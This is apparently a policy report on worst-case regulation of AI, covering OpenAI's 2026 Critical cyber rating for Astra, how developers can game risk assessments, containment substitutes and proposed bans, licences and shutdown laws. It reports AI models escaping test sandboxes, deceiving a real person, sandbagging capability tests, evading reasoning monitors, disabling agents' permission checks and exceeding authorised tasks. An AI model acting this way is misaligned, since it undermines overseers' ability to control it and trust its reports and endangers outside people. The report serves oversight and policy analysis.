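Someone still has to decide how much certainty is enough. Suppose a model fails in all 20 independent attempts to break into a well-defended system. A model with a true success rate of 14% would produce that result about one time in 20, so testers who want 95% confidence can only rule out rates above 14%. To rule out rates above 1%, they need about 300 failures in a row. A rule that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" without specifying a success rate and a confidence level leaves the developer to choose both.

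OpenAI also applies this burden of proof when it monitors its own research. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

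The largest public test of the "cannot rule out" approach came on 7 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. The company had rated earlier models no higher than High.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it restricted or released |
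|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical, and the safety policy needed to change | It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The new security requirements were in place | It restarted the large training run |
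| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level | It planned to release Astra but give its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first |
| 3 September | Its safeguards were sufficient for release | It began the general release, with safeguards against cyber misuse |

The "cannot rule out" finding only partly explains the training pause, which was also a response to the Hugging Face attack carried out by a different OpenAI model.

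By September OpenAI had positive evidence. It reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. The early restriction was therefore justified. If OpenAI had waited for proof to tighten its controls, it would have worked with Astra under weaker security for up to three and a half weeks longer.

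The episode also exposed a gap in the policy. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't describe that standard. OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached this level, but on 18 August it was still describing the update as future work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was in progress.

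OpenAI stopped only the development work that failed its new controls. Its policy requires the missing safeguards to be specified before work resumes, and a defender can say that OpenAI was specifying them as it went. But a company that writes the standard while its model is on hold has an obvious interest in a standard the model can meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already complained that at the High level it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" to prevent misuse.

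OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing the model's behaviour as well as filters and monitoring. In one experiment, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI clarified in the Astra system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

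One safeguard, OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, had also become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI has mostly seen this evasion under such instructions, and a worst-case assessment should include that condition.

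### How much of the decision was about consequence

OpenAI's first step came close to a consequence-based rule. The company tightened its controls because of what Astra might be able to do, without estimating how many people would misuse it or how often they would succeed.

Probability was already part of the trigger, though. OpenAI defines its capability thresholds as levels that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and a test can rule out a capability only to some degree of confidence. The release decision then depended largely on probability. OpenAI asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and according to its compliance document, it considers the scale and probability of the remaining risk.

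A regulator applying a strict consequence-based rule would have asked whether OpenAI had reduced the severity of the worst outcome. Giving the most advanced functions only to selected testers makes misuse rarer, but someone who got past the limits would still be using the same model. OpenAI can also cut off an attacker's account because it keeps the weights on its own computers. That makes the worst case less severe if the company notices the attack before most of the damage happens. The regulator would probably have allowed some supervised use by defenders and refused the general release.

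Later releases followed the same pattern. In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model did not stay within its authorised tasks reliably enough. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber capability and High for the ability to speed up AI research, according to the assessment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So far, reaching the Critical level has led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but a model's failure to follow instructions reliably has been a bigger obstacle to release.

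### How people can manipulate the assessment

Every choice in the assessment gives a developer some room to make a dangerous system look safer. An auditor can find many attempts to do this by comparing documents and dates.

| Part of the assessment | How a developer can shrink the worst case | What an auditor would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | Split the effects of one flaw into many incidents, or report a single estimate just below the threshold | The same cause behind several "incidents", or an estimate of 48 deaths with no range around it |
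| Scenario | Leave out an accident, or assume that staff will regain control quickly | Failures at other companies that are missing from the list, or no record of a timed drill |
| Added capability | Compare the model with a rival's latest model instead of a fixed date | A baseline that has moved since the last assessment |
| Testing | Use weak tools or count refusals as inability | Scores that jump when outside testers get more time or a version that rarely refuses |
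| Credited safeguards | Treat several filters as independent when they share a weakness | One trick that defeats two or more of them |
| Ruling out | Change the warning level after seeing the score | A warning level with a later date than the test result |

A developer can have a legitimate reason to change a test. OpenAI retired two biology tests in the Astra system card. In one of them, some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a computer variable how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI still published Astra's results on both old tests, and both were well below the old warning levels, so readers can check that the change did not hide a warning. A rule could require developers to publish results on any test they replace.

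Vague promises are harder to audit because an auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they favour basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because the company calculates them with internal code. Its chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss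 some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general ability, so a limit based on it would not identify which harm a model could cause.

Opponents of a deployment can manipulate the process too. They can keep adding scenarios, as litigants could under the 1978 environmental regulation, or demand that a developer rule out a capability that nobody has a test for. A regulator can limit this by publishing, before testing begins, what evidence would count as ruling out a capability.

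The model may also distort the result by deliberately underperforming in capability tests. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. OpenAI's policy for a model that does this is to find a test that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. An auditor can't tell from the final scores alone whether the company needed to do either, so the auditor also needs access to the test transcripts and to a version of the model that outside experts can retrain.

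## Finding a substitute for distance when harm can spread anywhere

Planners rely on distance at hazardous sites because it does four jobs at once:

1. It caps how many people an accident can reach.
2. It gives people time to respond, since gas and floodwater take time to arrive.
3. It shows who is exposed. Officials can warn, evacuate or compensate everyone inside a circle on a map.
4. It leaves the activity possible somewhere else.

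Distance also keeps protecting people after every safeguard at the site has failed, because it doesn't depend on electricity or alert staff. An inspector can measure it, too.

A simple way to write the worst case is:

Worst case = people within reach × share of them harmed

Suppose 20,000 people live within reach of a chemical plant's largest possible gas leak, and the gas would kill a tenth of them, so the worst case is 2,000 deaths. If the company instead builds the plant at a site with 300 people within reach, the worst case falls to 30.

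Now suppose a company uses an AI system on computers in Chicago to control the heating for two million people over the internet. In the coldest week of winter, a command that shut off every boiler would kill one in 1,000 of those people, which is again 2,000 deaths. Moving the computers to northern Norway would change neither term, because the same two million people would still depend on them and a cold home would be just as dangerous.

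No site is then far enough away to meet a threshold of 1,000 deaths, so an official has to refuse the service everywhere or exempt it everywhere, unless something else reduces the number of people served or the share of them killed. If the company may serve only 500,000 people, the worst case falls to 500 deaths. Alternatively, each home could have a mechanical thermostat that turns the heating back on below 12°C, whatever the AI system commands. If that cut the share killed to one in 20,000, the worst case would be 100 deaths.

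### Local harm and harm that spreads

Officials can still use distance to restrict some AI deployments. An AI system that controls the gates of one dam can flood only one valley, and engineers can map where the water would go. Officials can treat the dam like any other hazardous site, for example by refusing AI control at dams above towns. They can treat a single chemical plant run by an AI system in a similar way.

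Harm stops being local if it can travel in any of these ways:

- Through networks, when a fault or an attack passes from one connected computer to others.
- Through copied weights, when people run the same model in places its developer has never heard of.
- Through many users, when each of them does a little harm and the total is large.
- Through identical failures, when copies of one system make the same mistake in many places at once.

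Identical failures at many sites are easy to overlook because the harm at each site looks local. Suppose a supplier installs the same controller at 30 dams and updates them all on the same night. An official who assesses each dam separately may find only modest worst cases and miss that one faulty update could open the gates at all 30. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in this way in 2024. A rule should therefore add up the potential harm across all sites that share a model or a source of updates.

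European law already uses the spread of harm to identify the most serious risks. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes the condition that harm can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". But the Act presumes a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities behind such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That threshold measures the computing used in training, and a small model that controlled every dam in a country could fall well below it.

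### Seven possible substitutes

Each of these measures can partly substitute for distance. Some make the worst case less severe, while others only make it less likely.

| Substitute | Job of distance it does | Effect on the worst case | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from networks | Caps reach | Lowers it if no connection exists; if software blocks the connection, lowers only the probability | Unexplained activity on outside computers, which people may notice only months later |
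| Limits on who has access | Leaves the activity possible for approved users | Mostly lowers the probability | Forbidden work in an approved account, or the same abilities in somebody else's model |
| Limits on function | Caps reach and leaves other uses possible | Lowers it for the forbidden use | An inspector finds the system connected to equipment it should not control |
| Limits on autonomy or speed | Gives time to respond | Lowers it if the harm builds up gradually | Staff take longer to stop the system in a drill than the assessment assumed |
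| Secure hosting | Gives time to respond, because the host can switch the model off | Lowers it only if the host acts before most of the harm is done | A stolen copy appears elsewhere, or nothing shows at all |
| Withholding weights | Keeps later restrictions possible | Same as for secure hosting | Someone leaks the weights, or a rival publishes a similar model |
| Diversity among systems | Caps how far one flaw can reach | Lowers it for a single flaw, but not for an attack on several systems | Supposedly separate systems make the same mistake on the same day |

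None of the seven does the third job well. A list of approved users shows who could misuse a model but not whom they could harm. Officials who restrict a networked AI system therefore can't warn or compensate a known group of neighbours, as they can around a chemical plant.

### Isolation and the test incidents of 2026

The most direct substitute is to cut the system off from everything it could damage. If a dam controller has no link to the outside world, a flaw in it can't reach another dam. But isolation removes most of the value of a product that people use over the internet. It also needs constant upkeep, because a technician who plugs in a laptop to install an update temporarily breaks the isolation.

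In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems during tests that should have contained them. After OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised the computers of three organisations. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, Anthropic concluded that a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests had left the models connected to the internet, and that they had not deliberately broken out.

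The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further cases. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model tried to deceive a real person outside the test. Anthropic said the model was "very difficult to shift", even after the company told it that real people were involved. A much smaller Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam.

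Some industry critics say many of these events were ordinary security lapses by the companies. That seems right for the three organisations, and better procedures would make such lapses rarer. For a worst-case assessment, though, the cause matters little, because the model could reach the same computers whether it broke through a barrier or somebody left a gap in it.

The incidents also show that isolation can fail without anyone noticing at first. Anthropic found its own cases only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. In late September, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had apparently tried to break into a national archive's website, starting four months earlier. The attempts seem to have failed, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents they were.

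Developers are making their models less likely to try to leave a test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened test environment and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by going outside it.

| Model | Share of tasks in which it used something outside the enclosure |
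|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

At those rates, Mythos 5 would go outside the enclosure about 700 times in 1,800 tasks, and Mythos 5.2 about 56 times. That is a large improvement in probability, but it doesn't limit what the model could do those 56 times. The test was also unusual, since ordinary work seldom requires leaving the enclosure. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in earlier models' output, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

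Before accepting that a system is isolated, an assessor should have someone who did not set it up check from outside that no connection exists. This check is needed because a simple misunderstanding exposed the three organisations.

### Limits on who has access

Anthropic has tried access limits on a large scale by offering one model at two safeguard levels. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but the company sends requests to write attacks using those flaws, along with requests for research biology, to a weaker model. Vetted organisations can do some of this work with Mythos 5.1, which was available only in the United States at its launch in September. The company kept the two levels for its November release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

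The arrangement serves distance's fourth purpose well, because approved users can continue restricted work and everyone else keeps most of the product. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust.

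Access limits do much less for the first job. They reduce the number of people who might start a catastrophe, but not the number it could harm. Suppose one user in ten million wants to cause a mass killing. A model with 50 million users would then have about five such users. A group of 5,000 vetted users would have an average of 0.0005, even if the vetting caught nobody. The expected number of such users falls by a factor of 10,000, but any who still had access could kill just as many people.

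Harm that adds up across users is an exception. If the danger is millions of small frauds, 5,000 users can't commit as many as 50 million can, so limiting access also makes the worst case less severe.

People can get around limits on access to a model by distilling it, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that Fable 5 checks for signs of distillation and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. If this defence fails, Anthropic may not find out until another company releases a new product.

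Misuse by an approved customer is easier to trace. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Those records could help investigators identify an attacker, but they don't stop an attack that nobody notices in time.

### Limits on function

A limit on function restricts what an AI system may control, regardless of who made it or how capable it is. In an opinion article that borrows from emergency management, CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* points out that a disaster requires a hazard to meet something vulnerable, so a landslide in an empty valley hurts nobody. The article therefore suggests banning AI from controlling critical infrastructure, such as power stations, gas lines and water treatment plants, and limiting the resources that people may put under an AI system's control.

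Limiting what an AI system can control is the closest substitute for keeping houses away from a tank. The limit is fairly easy to check because inspectors already visit most of these sites. They could usually see when it has failed, for example when a controller can open gates although its permit covers only advice. They would need to check again after each software update, since permissions tend to grow.

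Banning every use of AI at such sites would go too far. A ban can exempt programs that don't need to control anything, such as those that forecast the next day's electricity demand or search the plant's software for flaws.

The restriction can also be temporary. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests limiting automated decisions in some high-stakes industries until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines.

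However, a limit on function binds only the people who obey it. It stops an electricity company from handing its grid to an AI system, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using one to attack the grid from outside. To guard against that, officials have to protect the grid itself or limit the criminal's access to the model.

### Limits on autonomy and speed

Distance gives emergency services time to act before harm arrives. Limiting how long or how fast an AI system may act without human involvement can also give responders time to act.

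Osogami proposes a limit on the number of steps an AI agent may take on its own. He argues that each step is harmless by itself, because developers can identify and remove harmful actions in advance, and that a few steps are not much riskier. He adds that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of steps is safe when the agent has chosen them to reach a goal. In the simplest version of his rule, if sequences of up to T − 1 steps have proved very low-risk in practice, regulators can allow T steps. The limit then rises gradually as experience with longer sequences accumulates.

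This limit would help against harm that takes many steps, such as working through a company's network one computer at a time. It would help less at a dam, where a single command may be enough. Raising the limit gradually is also risky, because a sequence may become dangerous at a length nobody has tried. And if the limit applied to each agent separately, a thousand agents could take 100 steps each and share the results. Osogami's proposal is a position paper, supported by argument rather than a trial of the rule.

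A limit on speed is easier to turn into a number. Suppose the heating company's equipment can pass on new commands to no more than 1% of its customers per hour, or 20,000 people. If staff notice a dangerous command and stop it within five hours, it reaches 100,000 people, and the worst case falls from 2,000 deaths to 100. If they take two days, it reaches 960,000 people and could kill 960. The assessment therefore depends on how quickly staff can notice a problem and stop it, and only a surprise drill tests both.

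The limit has to be outside the AI system's control, as with a gate motor that physically can't turn any faster, because an AI system may work around limits set in software. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. The company says the model was trying to finish its user's task, and that these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That could still mean almost 100 cases in every million outputs.

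Some limits could be built into computer chips. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, part of an essay against building AI with broadly human-level abilities, proposes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, run no faster than a set speed and stop when their permission expires. The chips could also behave differently depending on where they are, so the rule could again depend partly on location. The essay accepts that such limits would need regular tightening, because better algorithms and faster hardware would let people do more with fewer chips.

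Any limit on speed or autonomy has drawbacks. An electricity grid sometimes needs a response in less than a second, and, as Maas warned, a person who must approve thousands of steps may stop reading them. These limits suit systems where a delay of minutes or hours does little harm.

### Secure hosting and published weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights on guarded computers and lets people use the model only through an online service can still restrict it after release by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. Mythos 5 was unavailable to customers for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls.

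Being able to withdraw a model helps against harm that needs the model to keep running, such as an attack that continues for days, but not if the model has already given someone the instructions for making a pathogen.

Hosting can also fail without the developer noticing, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and the service runs as usual. Bernardi and colleagues mention Meta's Llama, which leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

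Members of the UK's House of Lords have proposed giving a minister the power to order a data centre or AI system to shut down in an emergency. Mondaq reports that the government rejected the idea, saying that the country cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent development or misuse elsewhere. The objection is fair for copies abroad, but weaker for an AI controller in a British power station, which a minister could order the operator to disconnect.

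A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. Weights are a file of numbers, and every copy works as well as the first. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own computers without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch the model off, correct it or see what it is doing. Deleting the original leaves all the copies, which can themselves be copied. When a carmaker recalls a car, it can look up the owners, and most of them want the repair. The developer of an open model usually can't look up who has a copy, and the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies.

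Safeguards also aren't reliable once a model's weights are published. Bernardi and colleagues cite research showing that small teams with access to the weights can remove safeguards cheaply. Some safeguards are harder to undo, such as training a model to forget dangerous knowledge.

A developer can start with secure hosting and release the weights later, but can't recall them once they are released. If assessors are unsure how dangerous a model is, hosting it first keeps both choices available while they learn more. Sunstein reasons the same way about paying for an option to prevent an irreversible harm.

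The delay postpones the benefits of open weights, which, according to Bernardi and colleagues, encourage innovation, let outsiders examine a model and keep a few companies from holding all the power. The danger from published weights can also shrink over time, even though publication can't be undone. For example, an old model's ability to find software flaws matters less once people have fixed those flaws.

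Withholding a model's weights may only delay others from building an equivalent. Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more groups could make one. Mosaic was advertising its own service, so costs may be falling more slowly than that, but few would dispute that they are falling.

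### Diversity among systems

Using several unrelated AI systems instead of one limits how many people a single flaw can harm. Suppose four companies with different AI systems each heat the homes of 500,000 people, instead of one company heating the homes of all two million. Each system has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that shuts off the heating for all of its company's customers.

| | One system | Four unrelated systems |
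|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the worst single flaw | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one such failure in a year | 1% | About 3.9% |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 20 |

A regulator who looks only at expected deaths has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Under a rule with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, the four systems pass and the single system does not. Diversity therefore lowers the worst case from a single flaw. Each failure would be smaller, but at least one failure becomes almost four times as likely.

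The calculation assumes that the systems are unrelated. Two products with different names can share their weights, as Fable and Mythos do, and a distilled model may inherit the flaws of its source model. An auditor should ask where each model came from and give all the systems the same unusual inputs to see whether they make the same mistakes. Systems with unrelated models may still rely on the same cloud provider. A determined attacker could also find a separate flaw in each of the four, so diversity protects better against accidents than against attacks.

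### Resilience as a cap on harm

Supporters of societal resilience would put most of the effort at the other end, where the harm arrives. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to a disaster into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most limits on AI models act on the first two stages. The authors want more work on the other three, which they call adaptation. They give examples for an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure:

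- To avoid the dangerous use, governments can cooperate to catch cyberterrorists and get better at detecting intruders.
- To defend against it, companies can use AI to find and patch flaws before attackers do.
- To remedy the damage, hospitals can keep backup power, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

The argument for this approach is strongest where limits on models don't work well. Bernardi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect those limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A hospital generator, by contrast, works whether a licensed AI controller, a stolen model or a storm caused the blackout.

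In the formula, resilience reduces the share of people harmed. If generators, heated shelters and a well-practised restart prevented 95% of the 10,000 deaths in the grid example, the worst case would be 500 deaths, and the AI controller would fall below a threshold of 1,000. Resilience can also lower the worst case in biology. However, when a company that makes DNA to order screens its orders for dangerous sequences, it makes an attack less likely but does not limit the harm from a pathogen that gets through.

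Evidence suggests that patching with AI can work on a large scale. Jacobs reports that about 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos from April 2026, and that by June its users had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. But he told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results, so the earlier rounds had missed a lot. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

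This kind of resilience depends partly on restricting the model. The defenders had time to search for flaws because Anthropic gave them the model before it offered a restricted version to everyone else. If it had published the weights in April, attackers could have begun searching the same day. Bernardi and colleagues accept this connection and recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt, and using the most advanced models for defence before similar ones become widespread.

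The main weakness of their proposal, as they acknowledge, is that adaptation takes time. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while AI models can change within months. Some damage may also become permanent before anyone adapts. Backup power can limit the deaths from a blackout, but nothing comparable is ready for a new contagious disease, which can spread around the world before there is a vaccine. Limits on the model remain necessary for harms like this, even if they only make the harm less likely.

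An official who counts resilience in the worst case also has to decide how much credit to give it. Under the strict test in the American chemical rule, a generator would not count, because it works only if it starts when needed. That would be too strict for a blackout, since hospitals can test their generators regularly. The official could count only equipment that is already installed and has recently passed a test under full load, and count each generator only for as long as its stored fuel would last.

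## Choosing a legal restriction and making it hold

A severity threshold has no effect until a law attaches a restriction or duty to it. The strictest option is a ban, and the lightest is a duty to report. Between them, a law can forbid a system until someone shows it is safe, license it with conditions, or let an official or judge stop it in an emergency. By the end of 2026, politicians in Europe and the United States had enacted or proposed nearly all of these options. Most of these laws and proposals use catastrophic harm to choose which models to cover, then reintroduce probability through words such as "unreasonable", "foreseeable" or "imminent".

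### Bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned a list of practices since February 2025. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but most of the bans in Article 5 don't depend on that definition. A company that builds a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet breaks the law, however unlikely the database is to hurt anyone. The ban on manipulative systems covers only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

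Legislators can ban a practice by category, as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does. But Article 5 is a poor model for a rule about catastrophes, because the practices on its original list threaten people's rights more than their lives. The Act classes AI control of a power grid as "high-risk" instead of banning it, so a company may use it after meeting the conditions.

A British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, comes closer to a consequence-based ban. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill targets any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get around or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally deployed or operated such a system could go to prison for life.

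That definition leaves out probability, so it covers any system that could harm the country, even one that almost certainly never would. The draft doesn't quantify serious damage either, so a court would have to decide whether a model that can break into police computers qualifies. If nothing had yet gone wrong, the prosecution would have to rely mostly on capability tests, which are uncertain.

Under the draft, a developer who does not intend to build such a system commits an offence only if they recklessly disregard a substantial risk of developing one or helping to develop one. Proving a substantial risk would normally require an estimate of likelihood, but the court presumes one if the developer's work materially improves any of four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.

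The presumption helps prosecutors, because experts can test whether a model has become better at hacking but can't measure how close it is to superintelligence. It also greatly widens the offence. Many new general-purpose models are better at attacking software than the ones before them, so the presumption would apply to their developers. The case would then depend on whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

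The bill has little chance of passing. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were considering narrower measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that private members' bills very rarely become law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American ban the same month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which resembles the British test. The other covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could meet the second definition without being able to hurt anyone, so that part of the bill restricts capability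 regardless of consequence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and its support was unclear.

### Bans that last until someone shows safety

Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would end when officials finished those preparations, so a developer couldn't shorten it by building a safer model.

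A law can instead forbid a release only while the risk is unreasonable. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited anyone from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The bill covered harms based on their severity, but judging whether a risk is unreasonable also requires considering how likely the harm is.

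New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 as part of its RAISE Act, but the state amended the law before it was due to take effect in January 2027. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes New York's law as similar to California's SB 53, a reporting law with no such prohibition. That suggests the ban on deployment did not survive, but confirming this requires checking the amended statute.

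### Licences and outside inspectors

Under a licence, nobody may run the system until an official gives permission, and the permission comes with conditions. A licence for the grid controller might allow it in one district, with a manual crew on shift and an inspection after every software update.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license inspectors rather than models. It would require any developer that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department.

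These inspectors would check whether the company's mitigation of catastrophic risk was "acceptable." Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. This is close to the expected-value rule. The hypothetical $10 billion AI system from earlier would pass or fail depending on which estimate of the disaster's probability the inspector accepted.

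The company chooses its inspector, and that choice could therefore decide the result. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel advising Newsom suggested that state officials consider assigning the auditors. FRONTIER relies more on the threat of an inspector losing its licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the inspector had verified turned out to fall short, unless the inspector had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice.

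FRONTIER would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists an exception for rules about how people use and deploy AI. So a state could still require an electricity company to get a licence before giving an AI system control of its switches.

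### Orders to stop one model

An emergency power lets officials stop a single model without banning a whole class. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

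Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

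Newsom's panel also recommended letting California order the immediate shutdown of an AI system in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor released this and other recommendations, including a cap on the use of AI to design its own successors, on 18 November. CalMatters explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Legislators could propose bills to carry out the recommendations from 7 December.

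The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

Requiring harm to be "imminent" excludes most of the cases that a worst-case rule is meant for. The grid controller could cause a blackout in any winter, but a lawyer couldn't show on any particular day that the blackout was imminent. Published weights raise the same problem. An attack using them may be years away, but the last chance to prevent it is before publication. A drafter can solve this by requiring the irreversible step, rather than the harm, to be imminent.

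Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft also limit how the harm may arise. Under FRONTIER, the model has to do one of these things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

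A controller that blacked out a region through an ordinary error would probably do none of these things, so a law with a threshold of 50 deaths might not cover an accident that killed 10,000.

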